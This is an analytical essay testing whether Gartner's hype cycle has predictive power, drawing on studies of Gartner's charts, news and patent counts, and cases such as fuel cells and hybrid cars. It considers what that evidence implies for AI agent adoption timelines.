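# Do technology hype cycles predict anything, and what follows for the timelines of AI agents?

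## What the hype cycle claims and how it could be tested

The hype cycle is a curve showing how people's expectations of a new technology change from its first appearance to its everyday use. Expectations rise sharply, collapse, and then climb again more slowly as the technology matures. Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice on business technology, introduced the curve in 1995 and publishes dozens of charts every year that place specific technologies along it. Managers use the charts to decide when to buy. Commentators use the curve more loosely, as a reason to think that a hyped market is about to fall or that a disappointing technology will come back.

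That looser use amounts to a forecast, and it now bears on AI agents (also called "agentic AI"), which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places them at the top of the curve. Whether that position predicts what will happen to them depends on what exactly the curve is claimed to show.

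### Origin

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the term "hype cycle" in her January 1995 report *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. Word Spy's dictionary entry *hype cycle* quotes Fenn telling companies to evaluate important technologies early in "the inevitable cycle of hype and disillusionment" and to wait before adopting the merely useful ones. Fenn had noticed that interest in new technologies tended to rise and fall, and that many then dropped out of sight and started to reappear a year or two later, according to *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, an Irish Times interview with her co-author Mark Raskino.

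Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, presented an earlier version of the idea. The article drew two curves for a successful business technology, one for its usefulness to computing departments and one for its publicity, which could be measured by counting trade-press articles, conferences and vendors' advertisements. Publicity came first. IBM's database DB2, for example, got most of its attention between 1983 and 1985, became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990. Fosdick's explanation was that the press needs headlines and that industry analysts, including Fosdick, earn more from talks about trends than from talks about mature products. But Fosdick supported the curves with only three case histories and acknowledged being unable to verify them quantitatively.

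### The five stages

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes the signs of each stage. The cycle starts with a technology trigger (Gartner now calls it the innovation trigger), which can be a breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release that gets the industry talking. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist at this stage. Before the *peak of inflated expectations*, journalists speculate about how the technology will affect business and society, and the first products, which are expensive and hard to use, go on sale. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, though Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to eventually cost about $5. At the peak, many start-ups enter the market. Many companies look into the technology, but most of them don't act on it yet.

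Then the first products fail publicly and press coverage turns negative. In the *trough of disillusionment*, media interest fades, apart from a few cautionary tales, and many suppliers merge or close. The survivors keep fixing the problems that early customers report. On the *slope of enlightenment*, second- and third-generation products appear and moderately adventurous companies start pilots, while conservative ones stay wary. The *plateau of productivity* begins when mainstream buyers adopt the technology, its benefits are clear and the product mostly works out of the box.

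An outsider could check two of these signs because they are numbers. Adoption is often well under 5 percent of the potential market at the start of the slope and about 30 percent at the start of the plateau. The other signs are matters of judgement, and Gartner's analysts agree among themselves on a technology's position. Linden and Fenn explain that hype counts for more in the early stages and maturity for more in the later ones.

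### Two curves on one axis

The weighting shifts because the hype cycle is really two curves. Raskino described a wave of social excitement that rises and dissipates, and a spread of actual use that starts with a few adopters, ramps up and tails off. The wave is bell-shaped. The spread is the S-curve that economists and sociologists have long used for the diffusion of innovations, and Gartner treats technical maturity as following a similar path. Gartner publishes no formula for the combination, but the simplest one would be:

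E(t) = a · exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²) + b / (1 + exp(−k(t − c)))

The first term is a bell of height *a* and width *s*, centred on time *m*. The second is an S-curve with steepness *k* that is halfway up at time *c* and levels off at *b*. If *c* comes long after *m*, excitement fades before the technology works well, and a trough opens between the peak and the later rise. There is no trough if *c* comes early enough, and if *b* is close to zero, the result is a fad.

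Adding the bell curve to the S-curve is a problem because they measure different things. The bell curve measures excitement, using press articles or a similar measure, while the S-curve measures performance or the share of firms that use the technology. There is no fixed way to convert articles into a percentage of firms, yet the conversion chosen affects how deep the trough looks and whether the plateau is above or below the peak. The six free parameters can also produce a fad, a quiet success or the full cycle, so a good fit after the event is weak evidence for the hype cycle.

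Gartner labeled the vertical axis "visibility" in 2003 and changed the label to "expectations" in 2009, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. Raskino explained the newer label as people's belief in the future value of the innovation. Attention and expectations can differ, since a technology in the trough may get plenty of press, all of it bad. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, call the measurement of the variable "equivocal" for this reason. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's treatment of 46 energy technologies and urged the firm to base the chart on an explicit mathematical model.

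There is still a case for watching expectations because, as Shi and Herniman point out, adoption curves have little or no predictive power before anyone has adopted anything, which is when investors and planners have to decide. The objection is to joining expectations and adoption in a single curve. A reader of a critical blog post by Gerard, a systems administrator who writes about blockchain, noticed that after the trough the line starts to show the adoption of technologies already known to have succeeded, and Gerard agreed. If so, the curve recovers partly because failed technologies have dropped off it.

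### How long it is supposed to take

Linden and Fenn sort technologies into three speeds. "Fast-track" technologies need two to four years, and their examples, instant messaging and text messages, skipped the peak and the trough. "Normal" ones take five to eight years. "Long-fuse" technologies, such as e-mail and the Internet, take one or two decades. The warning signs of a long fuse include a science-fiction fascination that far exceeds the technology's capabilities, a shortage of skilled people, and a need for new infrastructure or major changes in how businesses work. Artificial intelligence was one of their examples.

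Gartner's other statements do not match these. Raskino told The Irish Times that cycles last 10 to 30 years. The explanatory text published with Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) gives "between three and five years" as a frequent duration. Together, these ranges cover nearly everything from two years to thirty, so no single technology could contradict them. One can instead test the *time to plateau*, the estimate in bands such as "2 to 5 years" that Gartner's analysts attach to a named technology on a dated chart.

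### Four claims that could fail

The hype cycle contains at least four ideas, though people who cite it usually take it as one. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

1. Shape: most new technologies go through a rise, a fall and a second rise.
2. Recovery: a technology that has disappointed people will usually come back and reach the plateau.
3. Timing: the stages take about as long as Gartner estimates.
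4. Placement: an analyst can tell, at the time, which stage a technology is in.

To test the shape, a researcher would have to fix a list of technologies before looking at their histories, choose one measure of attention or expectations, and count how many follow the curve. The claim fails if most of the list shows a single hump, a steady climb or a string of irregular spikes. Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies go through the pattern "inevitably", because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology", but they softened this claim in the same document with a list of special cases. "Phoenix" technologies, including intelligent agents (an earlier generation of agent software), keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" basically work, but too few people want them. Others go extinct before the plateau, or disappear into other products. These categories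 are sensible, but if every departure from the curve gets its own category, no history can count against the curve. A fair test therefore has to score these cases as misses for the standard shape.

Investors in a fallen technology rely on the claim that it will recover. Testing that claim requires counting how many of the technologies that entered the trough reached the plateau. A low share would refute it. Raskino says about 40 percent of the innovations Gartner tracks eventually plateau, while the rest get stuck somewhere. He gave no count behind the number, and it covers all tracked innovations, including any that never had a trough, so it does not directly measure recovery from the trough. It does cast doubt on the idea that recovery is normal. Name changes also complicate the count. Raskino's example is "application service provider", a label that failed before the same idea returned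 as "software as a service". A researcher who counts that as a recovery has to apply the same rule to every other failed label, and should write the rule down beforehand.

If technologies regularly missed their forecast time bands, that would be evidence against the hype cycle's claims about timing. The natural measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that come true on time. A hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how wide the bands are, because wide bands are easier to hit.

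Placement is the hardest of the four, and any practical use depends on it. Someone who sees enthusiasm fall has to know whether it is the start of the trough, a dip on the way to a higher peak, or the end. The claim fails if later data show that the stages recorded at the time were no more accurate than guesses. Linden and Fenn admit that the fastest technologies are difficult to detect in advance. In support of the claim, CIO Wiki cites a 1999 e-business chart in which Gartner correctly predicted both the dot-com crash and the later return of e-business as ordinary business, but this is one chart, picked out after the event from a firm that publishes dozens a year.

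Gartner makes forecasts when it prints a number of years next to each technology on its chart. One defence is that it never meant the curve for forecasting, and Linden and Fenn do call it an educational tool and recommend other methods for ranking investments. Readers who use the curve only as a caution against buying in a craze or giving up in a slump need assume only that enthusiasm is a poor guide to value. Published tests disagree about how well the model holds up. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) found inconsistencies in Gartner's own records, while Shi and Herniman describe most other academic work as confirming that hype occurs.

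### Counting and scoring

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. Raskino's 40 percent is a base rate whose reference class is everything Gartner tracks. For AI agents, the reference class could instead be business software, the long-fuse technologies, or the phoenixes, and each would probably give a different number. There is no formula for choosing the right class, so a forecaster can only give reasons for the choice and check how much the answer changes with another class.

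*Calibration* and the *Brier score* are two measures of how good probability forecasts are. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events they give a 70 percent chance should happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an analyst gives one technology an 80 percent chance of reaching the plateau within five years and another a 30 percent chance, and only the first gets there. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

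Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which technologies will succeed. If 40 percent of a group of technologies reach the plateau by the deadline, a forecaster who gives every one of them a 40 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. An analyst's placements are worth paying for only if they lead to forecasts with a lower (better) score.

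Survivorship bias can distort the base rate if a pattern is judged only by the cases that lasted long enough to be remembered. Fosdick's three histories cover DB2, UNIX and expert systems, all of which had found users by the time of writing. Gerard complains more generally that Gartner's curve leaves out the technologies that simply fail, which Gerard thinks is most of them.

*Censoring* is the problem that some technologies have not yet had time to recover or fail when the data end. Imagine 100 technologies that entered the trough at least five years ago, of which 30 have reached the plateau, 20 have failed and 50 are unresolved. Dropping the unresolved cases gives a recovery rate of 60 percent, while counting them as failures gives 30 percent. The eventual rate could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. When technologies take two decades to recover or fail, even a long series of charts leaves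 many cases unresolved. The uncertainty is smaller for a forecast that covers only the next five years, because it depends on how many technologies recovered within five years, and later recoveries count as misses.

### Capability, deployment and value

Testing the hype cycle requires an agreed outcome, and the plateau is an unclear one. Linden and Fenn's definition combines 30 percent adoption with benefits that users have seen and accepted, and the two can arrive years apart. For AI agents, it is better to separate three things: *capability*, what a system can do in tests; *deployment*, how widely people and firms use it; and *value*, the measurable benefit of that use.

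Gartner (2025) predicted that 40 percent of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent at the time. This is a forecast about a narrow kind of deployment, because software vendors could fulfil it by adding agents to products that customers already own, even if no one switches them on. Gartner's 2026 survey measures the share of organisations that have deployed agents, so the two percentages could move quite differently.

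A forecast about capability might say that by some date an agent will complete half of a set of software tasks that each take a skilled programmer a month. That could come true in a laboratory while most firms still hold off on adopting agents because they are waiting for security rules or for staff who know how to supervise the work. Adoption doesn't guarantee value either, since a firm can use agents every day and find no change in its costs. An optimist and a sceptic who disagree about whether agents "arrived on time" may therefore both be right, if the optimist is judging by test results and the sceptic by firms' accounts.

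## Evidence from Gartner's own charts over the years

Gartner has published its charts every year since 1995, so readers can follow a named technology from one year to the next, and nobody can revise the old placements with hindsight. However, the charts record the consensus of Gartner's analysts rather than measured public excitement, so a study of them mostly tests whether Gartner's placements fit Gartner's own model.

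That test is biased toward the hype cycle in one respect. Analysts have to place every technology they chart somewhere on the curve, even one that never had a peak. Paths taken from the charts should therefore look more like the hype cycle than the real histories do. If few technologies complete the cycle even on the charts, that is stronger evidence against the model than the same result from neutral data would be.

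### Forty-six energy and utility technologies

Steinert and Leifer combined Gartner's energy and utility reports from 2003 to 2009 into one series and examined how the firm had treated the 46 technologies in it. They also collected outside data on three of them: tidal power, photovoltaic generation (solar panels) and integrated gasification combined cycle, a type of power plant that turns coal into gas before burning it. They counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure users' interest, then compared the results with Gartner's procedure. They were strongly critical of the procedure. Gartner had no stated mathematical relation between such measurements and a position on the curve, so two analysts with the same counts could place a technology in different stages without either being wrong.

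Six years later, Dedehayir and Steinert searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence that hype cycles really occur. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, so they suggested keeping the idea of hype but not necessarily the hype cycle. Researchers could instead look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing life-cycle models. Steinert worked on both papers and both draw on Gartner's records, so their findings are not independent.

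### What seven yearly charts can show

The charts from 2003 to 2009 span only six years, so they are limited evidence of whether technologies complete the cycle. For a technology just starting its cycle on the first chart, the table compares those six years with the durations that Linden and Fenn gave.

| Type of technology | Years for the whole cycle | Share of the cycle that fits into six years |
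|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | 2 to 4 | all of it |
| Normal | 5 to 8 | 75 to 100 percent |
| Long-fuse | 10 to 20 | 30 to 60 percent |

Energy technologies have several of the features that Linden and Fenn associate with a long fuse, such as regulation and the need for new infrastructure. Fuel cells, one of their examples, need a distribution network. Few such technologies could have completed the cycle on these charts even if Gartner had been entirely right. Their failure to complete it is therefore weak evidence against the model, and even weaker evidence about software, which doesn't require building new power stations first.

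Measuring speed in stages a year would reduce the problem of a short window because it can use partial journeys. A technology that moves steadily has the same speed whether the charts cover its whole journey or only the middle. But an average speed does not separate whether technologies move at all from whether they move on schedule. If a quarter of the technologies advanced one stage a year while the rest stood still, the average would be 0.25 stages a year. The average would be the same if every technology were on pace to reach the plateau in 20 years.

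Technologies that disappeared from the charts could also bias the average. It would be too low if they left because they had succeeded, since their last advance went unrecorded, and too high if they left because they were stuck, since their later years without progress went unrecorded.

### Two decades of emerging technologies

Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed a longer and broader run of charts. He read the emerging-technologies chart every year and began the project after searching for an article that looked back over the old ones and finding nothing useful, according to Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* reports that the predictions held up "not that well." Of the more than 200 technologies Mullany counted, more than 50 appeared in a single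 year and never again, and only a handful moved along the curve as Gartner had predicted.

The technologies on Gartner's first chart, from 1995, had different fates. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that it is now background noise, in Mullany's phrase. Emergent computing dropped out of sight. Speech recognition appeared close to the end of the curve but took decades longer. According to CIO Wiki, Gartner's 2018 chart still put it two or three years away from mass adoption. The technology did succeed, but the 1995 chart had placed it too far along the curve, and someone who trusted that position would have bought far too early.

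CIO Wiki also gives a later count of more than 250 technologies, about 65 of which appeared only once. That is about a quarter, as in the earlier count, but the two counts cover mostly the same charts, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The technologies that appeared once include "truth verification" in 2004 and "social TV" in 2011. A single appearance can't show whether a technology followed the curve. These cases do count against Gartner's selection, since its analysts picked each one for a chart of the technologies most worth watching and dropped it a year later.

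Other technologies stayed on the charts longer but followed only part of the curve. Mesh networking, in which devices pass data to each other without a central hub, first appeared in 2003 and was on nine of the next eleven years' charts, but never got past the trough. WiMax, a wireless standard that competed to become the fourth generation of mobile networks, was at the peak in 2005 and in the trough in 2006, then disappeared from the charts. Call centres, outsourced IT and enterprise resource planning (software that runs a company's core processes) first appeared in the trough, in 2003 and 2004, so Gartner's charts never showed them rising or peaking.

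### The Economist's estimate

By August 2024, share prices of the Western firms behind the AI boom had fallen by 15 percent in a few weeks, and technologists were answering doubters by pointing to the hype cycle, in which a slump comes before success. The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, checked this argument by extending Mullany's work with Gartner's data and some further calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from first appearance through excitement and gloom to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten never recover. Many other technologies reach widespread use without a slump.

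The article did not list the technologies, state a rule for deciding when one had become widespread, or explain how it counted those still in the trough when the data ended. If The Economist counted all of those as lost, censoring makes its estimate of six in ten too high.

Outcomes are hard to judge even for famous technologies. CIO Wiki lists cloud computing among the handful that followed the curve fairly well, with a peak around 2009, while The Economist says it rose in a nearly straight line, without euphoria or bust. They also disagree about 3D printing. CIO Wiki notes that households never took it up but that industrial use had grown to $10 billion, and advises readers not to write off the hype cycle because of it. The Economist mentions the talk of a printer in every home and lists 3D printing among the technologies that have not come back, at least not yet.

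Social media is a third such case. Gartner analyst Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that "social" was entering the trough, whereas The Economist found that consumers' use of it had only gone up. Both could be right, since Raskino was talking about expectations and The Economist about adoption. But anyone counting completed cycles has to choose one measure, and two careful people could easily get different totals from the same charts.

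### How many technologies enter the trough

The Economist's two estimates imply a number that the article did not print, the share of all technologies that enter the trough in the first place. Call it *T*. Four in ten of those technologies recover, and the ones that recover are the fifth that complete the full path. So:

0.4 × T = 0.2, and T = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

Out of every 100 technologies, about 50 enter the trough. About 20 of these go on to widespread use and 30 do not. The other 50 never enter it, either because they succeed quietly or because they vanish or stall earlier.

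This calculation assumes that both estimates describe the same set of technologies, that everything in the trough had a peak first, and that everything that climbs out reaches widespread use. If a quarter of those that climb out then stall on the slope, *T* rises to 0.2 / (0.4 × 0.75), or about two-thirds. Technologies that first appear in the trough, as enterprise resource planning did, also raise *T*, since they can recover without having completed the whole path. Rounding also affects the result. If "a fifth" means anything from 15 to 25 percent, and the recovery rate is between 35 and 45 percent, *T* could be anywhere from a third to 71 percent.

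Raskino's estimate that about 40 percent of innovations eventually plateau covers everything Gartner tracks, while The Economist's four in ten covers only technologies that entered the trough. If 40 technologies in 100 reach the plateau and 20 of those pass through the trough, the other 20 must come from the 50 that never entered it. The success rate would then be 40 percent in both groups, so knowing that a technology had slumped would not help an investor judge its chances.

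That calculation is weak evidence, because the two estimates may describe quite different populations. Gartner had 1,963 profiles across 90 charts in the year before Raskino's interview, far more than the couple of hundred technologies in Mullany's count. Still, the technologists who took AI's slump in 2024 as a good omen would be right only if technologies in the trough did better than technologies that had never slumped, and neither estimate supports that.

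### A study cited for the opposite result

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites an apparently larger study, an analysis of 151 technologies, as showing that most pass through all five stages before becoming widely accepted. If so, it would contradict The Economist's figure of "perhaps a fifth".

The original doesn't support this. *Picking the ICT technology winners* (Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, 2020) ranked 151 technologies from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017. Its abstract lists six analyses: a ranking index, a "technology power" index, a second power index that compares each technology with the others, a "triangulation" index, a search for weak signals and a search for outliers. None of these counts how many technologies went through the stages in order. The top three were augmented reality, human augmentation (technology that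 extends people's physical or mental abilities) and quantum computing. CIO Wiki describes quantum computing as having been on the charts since the 2000s and still a decade away, so a ranking that puts it third can't be measuring progress to the plateau.

The dates also make Truong's reading nearly impossible. The charts run from 2008 to 2017, so a technology that entered after 2012 could not have been seen to finish even at Gartner's five-year pace. Most of the 151 technologies could have completed all five stages on these charts only if they had entered early and moved at close to top speed. *Analysis of 2017 Gartner’s Three Megatrends to Thrive the Disruptive Business* covers the same charts and also compares trends. Truong's review describes the literature more fairly when it notes that few studies have systematically validated the hype cycle with real-time data.

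### Renamed and dropped technologies

All of these counts depend on recognising a technology from one chart to the next, but Gartner often changes the names. According to CIO Wiki, data analysis appeared as "data mining" in the 1990s, as "analytics" in the 2000s and as "big data" from 2010. The idea goes back further, since Linden and Fenn describe data mining as a merger of machine learning with regression models from statistics. A researcher who matches names exactly will therefore count one idea that took decades to succeed as several technologies that never finished the cycle.

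Technologies also leave the charts for reasons unrelated to failure. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) explains why it dropped three that year. Gartner merged "operational AI systems" into the entry for AI engineering and moved data labelling to its chart for data science and machine learning. It removed "AI maker and teaching kits" because of "a lack of hype".

The last reason is strange because, according to the model, a technology that people have stopped talking about is in the trough and may well be on its way back. If analysts delete technologies at that point, the charts won't show whether they later recovered or failed for good, which removes some of the evidence on how common recovery is.

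The same chart also shows the reverse problem, in which the name stays the same but the technologies under it change. Cloud AI services moved backwards between 2023 and 2024. Gartner explained that many new services built on generative AI had come to market and that customers were having trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. This is a reasonable description of the market, but a researcher measuring stages per year would record a step back even though the older services had not become less mature and newer ones had joined them under the same heading.

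A modest amount of renaming would overturn the claim that most technologies in the trough never return. By The Economist's figures, 40 percent of the technologies in the trough recover and 60 percent are lost. If a share *x* of the lost ones had really come back under another name, the true recovery rate would be 0.4 + 0.6*x*, which exceeds one half when *x* is more than one in six. One in six isn't far-fetched, since besides software as a service, Raskino mentioned 3D printing, which people were starting to call additive manufacturing.

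The finding that few technologies complete the full cycle is more secure. Only about half entered the trough, so even if every technology lost there had recovered unnoticed, no more than about half could have completed the cycle. For most technologies to have followed the curve, well over half must have entered the trough and nearly all of the lost ones must have recovered. The rounding in the charts leaves that possible, but they contain no evidence for it.

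The hype cycle can still be tested despite the renaming and dropping of technologies, but a study needs a written rule for when two names count as one technology, adopted before anyone looks at the outcomes. It should report results under a strict and a loose version of that rule. In *Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?*, Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed the literature and found problems including flaws in method and in the gathering of information. They ask for a mathematical version of the model, tested against data. Steinert and Leifer had asked for a mathematical model fifteen years earlier.

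AI agents show why the rule matters. In 2003, Linden and Fenn described "intelligent agents" as cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. Gartner's 2024 AI chart placed "multiagent systems" at the innovation trigger, and by 2026 Gartner had AI agents at the peak. If these entries are treated as one technology, it is more than twenty years old and has already disappointed people repeatedly, whereas a count that starts with the 2024 entry gives a new technology that went from trigger to peak in about two years. This choice affects any attempt to apply the six-in-ten figure to AI agents.

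### Gartner's defence

Gartner could answer most of this by saying that its charts are meant to guide decisions. According to its explanation, reproduced on CIO Wiki, most charts show where technologies stand relative to one another at a single moment. Gartner tells clients to use them to learn about a technology's promise, given their industry and appetite for risk. A bold company might adopt early and accept that some bets will fail, while a more moderate one would first want a sound cost-benefit analysis. Badenhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the hype cycle has some benefits, and found that academic writers and people in industry see it differently. A chart may be useful even if half its positions are wrong, provided it prompts a board of directors to ask why it wants a fashionable product.

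But Gartner also promises "a view of how a technology or application will evolve over time", which is a forecast. In presenting the firm's latest AI chart, Gartner analyst Haritha Khandabattu spoke of technologies "accelerating faster than expected", which implies an earlier expectation of their speed. Gartner's advice relies on forecasts too. The firm warns against giving up on a technology too soon, and what counts as too soon depends on how likely the technology is to recover.

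Suppose that staying with a slumping technology brings a gain *G* if it recovers and a loss *L* if it doesn't. With a 40 percent chance of recovery, staying pays when 0.4*G* is greater than 0.6*L*, so the gain has to be at least one and a half times the loss. If a third of the supposedly lost technologies really returned under new names, the chance is 60 percent, and a gain two-thirds the size of the loss is enough. A company deciding whether to keep a struggling project going would want to know which of these applies, and the charts alone can't settle it. (A company would also have to ask whether its own supplier would survive the slump, as the technology may recover without it.)

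Gartner's estimates of the years to mainstream adoption are easier to check. In June 2024 it gave embodied AI, which acts through a physical or virtual body, two to five years. It also put market penetration at less than 1 percent of the target audience and called the technology embryonic. If mainstream adoption still means something like the 30 percent that Linden and Fenn used, penetration has to double about five times by some point between mid-2026 and mid-2029. Gartner gives a range like this for every entry on the chart. Scoring each of these forecasts, including those for dropped entries, would test Gartner's timing much more directly than an average number of stages per year.

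## Evidence from news coverage, searches, sales and investment

Other researchers have looked for the hype cycle in things anyone can count, such as newspaper articles, web searches, patents, sales and venture capital. Counting avoids the bias built into Gartner's charts, but these series measure different things, so one can fall while another rises.

### Twenty-three published results

Dedehayir and Steinert criticised Gartner's records and also re-read 23 results published by other researchers. Those researchers had seen a full hype cycle in 9 of the results, but Dedehayir and Steinert saw one in only 4. They saw hype and disappointment without a recovery in another 9, and neither pattern in the remaining 10.

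The original authors' count is 39 percent and the reviewers' is 17 percent, so neither supports the claim that most technologies follow the curve. If the 23 results were a random sample, the reviewers' 4 out of 23 would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 37 percent. But the sample isn't random. People who study hype tend to pick hyped technologies, so a rise and fall is probably less common among technologies in general. Some of the 9 disappointments may also have recovered after the data ended.

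The reviewers counted 13 technologies that rose and fell, of which 4 (31 percent) recovered. The Economist put the share at four in ten. Both figures are below half, and with so few cases the difference between them means nothing.

Two sets of experts looked at the same results and disagreed about more than half of the supposed successes (9 versus 4), because there is no agreed standard for how far a line must fall to count as a trough or climb to count as a recovery. *Quantifying the Hype Cycle* (Choi and Geum, 2025) proposes to address this by describing the shape of each technology's graphs with numerical measures and using a clustering method to group similar ones. It treats technical progress, the market and expectations separately, which avoids adding press articles to sales.

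### How the choice of scale can create a trough

Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, show what happens when researchers do add unlike things. They wanted to derive the hype curve from research activity alone. In their model, the total number of scientific papers on a new subject follows an S-curve, so the number published each year rises and falls like a bell. Patents start later. Campani and Vaglio assume that inventors draw on all the knowledge accumulated so far, which makes the yearly number of patents follow an S-curve too. Their hype curve is the sum of the two yearly numbers:

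H(t) = 4e^(−r(t − m)) / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))² + b / (1 + e^(−r(t − m − d)))

The first term is papers per year, scaled to a peak of 1 at time *m*. The second is patents per year, which level off at *b*. The growth rate is *r*, and *d* is the delay between the two terms. *b* can be chosen freely, and Campani and Vaglio chose 0.5.

Algebraically, the curve dips and rises again, forming a trough, only if *r* × *d* is greater than ln(4/*b*). This threshold is about 2.1 when *b* is 0.5 and about 1.4 when *b* is 1. If *r* × *d* is 1.7 for some technology, the same papers and patents produce a trough when the researcher draws the patents as tall as the papers, but no trough when the researcher draws them half as tall.

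Campani and Vaglio tested the model mainly on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), which are used in screens, with more than 8,000 papers and roughly 20,000 patents. Papers took off in 1990 and patents in 1995. The papers peaked and the patents levelled off, as the model requires. But the patents followed so soon that the combined curve went from peak to plateau without a trough, the stage that gives the hype cycle its practical interest. Campani and Vaglio still consider the agreement reasonable and hope the model will help to justify Gartner's curve.

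### Fuel cells after the hype

A series that measures only one thing is easier to interpret. Ruef and Markard (2005) counted how often German-language daily newspapers wrote about fuel cells between 1994 and 2004. Fuel cells make electricity from hydrogen or natural gas. They also read the articles to see what the writers expected of stationary fuel cells, which supply buildings.

Coverage of fuel cells took off in 1997, peaked in 2001 and then collapsed. Until 1998 the few articles were optimistic but vague. From 1999 to 2001 the press focused on one product, a fuel cell heater that would also serve as a "power station in the cellar", and expected it to go on sale very soon. Journalists kept announcing imminent success even after some manufacturers missed a launch forecast for 2001. In May 2001 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a prediction that the heaters would compete on price within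 three or four years.

From 2002 the forecasts became more cautious, and none predicted a launch before 2010. The reasons were durability and cost. In 2003 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reported that the units lasted about two years, compared with twenty for ordinary heating, and cost €20,000 to €50,000 per kilowatt of electrical output. The head of Vaillant, a heating manufacturer, said the price would have to fall to about €1,000 per kilowatt to be competitive and did not know when the company would get there. Yet the articles remained hopeful about fuel cells in general.

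The people working on the technology reacted much less than the press did. Ruef and Markard counted the days of specialist conferences each year as a rough measure of activity. Conference days peaked in 2002, a year after newspaper coverage, then fell only moderately before settling at a high level. Part of the delay arose because organisers need several months to two years to prepare a conference. Research projects and public funding programmes are also slow to change, because they usually run for a fixed term once they start.

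Inertia can't explain everything, because new activity also began after the peak. Several heating manufacturers had entered the field around 2000, and from 2002 so many German public programmes started that almost every federal state had its own. Konrad and Ruef (2007), in *Hopes, Hypes & Disappointments*, charted ten industrial projects on stationary fuel cells in Germany and had recent news of eight. Sulzer Hexis, a Swiss pioneer, closed in 2005 after installing more than 100 early units, but a successor company was soon field-testing a new model.

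Konrad and Ruef explain this by separating expectations for a particular product, for a type of technology such as fuel cell heating, and for a broad goal such as a secure energy supply or a hydrogen economy. After 2001 the Germans, Austrians and Swiss pushed back the date for bringing fuel cell heating to market but kept the broad goals, which still justified the work. The hype had also left behind associations, research networks and funding schemes that did not depend on newspaper coverage.

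Konrad and Ruef acknowledge that in other cases disappointment led to deep cuts. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012), a study of the wider hydrogen boom, found that the damage was greatest where high hopes had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* (Konrad, Markard and colleagues, 2012) found that organisations that had joined mainly for their image left when expectations fell, while those that considered the technology strategically important stayed.

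All this is evidence of effort rather than use. A company can run field tests for years without selling a heater that households want. The fuel cell studies also come largely from one group of researchers and cover one technology in one part of Europe, so they show that work can continue after attention collapses, but not how often that happens.

### Internet telephony, gene therapy and superconductors

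*Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compares case studies of three hypes from very different fields to find out how much the pattern varies. Internet telephony sends phone calls as data over the internet, so a firm can offer it to customers who already have a connection. Gene therapy treats disease by changing or adding genes, and has to pass clinical trials. High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance and need much less cooling than earlier superconductors, though they still have to be kept far below freezing.

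The three cases differed both in the kind of technology and in the setting where people would use it. The study concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot", and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. This agrees with the fuel cell research, where a failed product forecast did limited harm as long as the broader hopes survived. Three cases are too few to say which kind of technology recovers most often, but they show that one standard curve with one standard length is a poor forecast for all three.

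Gartner deserves some credit for the first of these, internet telephony. In *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, Fenn (2002) described it as a "long-time trough resident" that was finally moving up the slope because companies were deploying it. Skype launched the following year, and calls over the internet became ordinary. But Fenn based the placement on actual deployments, and anyone who could see them would have had grounds for optimism without the curve.

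### Hybrid cars

Hybrid cars are a useful comparison because they succeeded. *A comparative study of hype cycles among actors within the socio-technical system* (Jun, 2012) measured three groups separately, using web searches for consumers, news reports for the media, and patent applications for manufacturers and researchers.

Searches and news coverage each followed a bell curve, about five quarters apart, and neither matched the market. Searches fell while sales kept rising. Patent applications followed something close to an S-curve as the market grew. An observer could therefore have seen either a fad or steady progress, depending on whether they had only the search data or only the patents.

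Searches may have fallen because more people had learned what a hybrid car is. Later they may search for a particular model, which a count of the general term misses. News coverage can fall for a similar reason, since a car that thousands of people already drive is no longer news. Attention can therefore fall whether a technology succeeds or fails.

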